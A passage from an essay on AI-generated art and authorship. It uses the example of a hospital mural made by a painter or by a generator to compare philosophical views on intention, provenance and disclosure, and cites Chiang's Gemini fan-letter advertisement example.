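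| Matravers | The painter staked something on each decision | The same, if the mural is meant as a gesture |
| Manovich | Nothing visible, since the usual picture happened to be right | The usual picture may be wrong next time |
| Functional view | The painter would have changed the design for another ward, and the generator had no facts to go on | Only the painter's success is likely to recur |
| Borrowed intention | The manager's intention was thinner than the painter's | Someone may have to explain or adapt the design |
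| Hertzmann | Only one mural has an artist | The hospital may value a relationship with one |

Even on the functional view, the generator and the painter differ here, because the generator matched the painter's mural by luck. Another AI system might read the ward's file, ask the sister about the patients, and leave out the pond because of her answer, even though it would have kept the pond for the children's ward. If its mural were also identical to the painter's, there would be no functional difference, and the hospital would have lost most of its practical reason to prefer the painter. Searle, Chiang, Matravers and Hertzmann would all still see a difference.

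Whether the hospital should care about what remains depends on what it wanted the mural to do. Chiang's example is a 2024 Google advertisement in which a father has Gemini write his daughter's fan letter to an Olympic athlete. Google withdrew the ad after a backlash. A child's own letter would have looked much like thousands of others, but the athlete would value it because the child meant it. Chiang doesn't object to shop-bought greeting cards, because everyone knows the sender didn't write the words.

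A mural can be like the letter or like the card. If the hospital tells families that an artist spent time with patients and made this for them, the visit is part of the gift, and a generated copy would make the statement false. If it only wants a less bleak corridor, it can put up the generated mural and say where it came from, though some families will mind. Arielli (2023), in *AI-aesthetics and the artificial author*, asks whether people's judgment of a work they admire should shift when they learn that AI made it. The hospital may only need to know that their judgment sometimes does shift.

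No one can tell from the picture alone which kind of mural it is. *From Aura to Trace* (2026) argues that skill, effort and provenance become fragile evidence of authorship once outputs look alike, so a hospital that cares about the visit should record it, including what it changed. A painter might tour the ward but ignore the sister, and leave out the pond only because it was tedious to paint. That painter would have had intentions, a reputation at stake and an afternoon with the patients, but would have understood the commission no better than the generator did.
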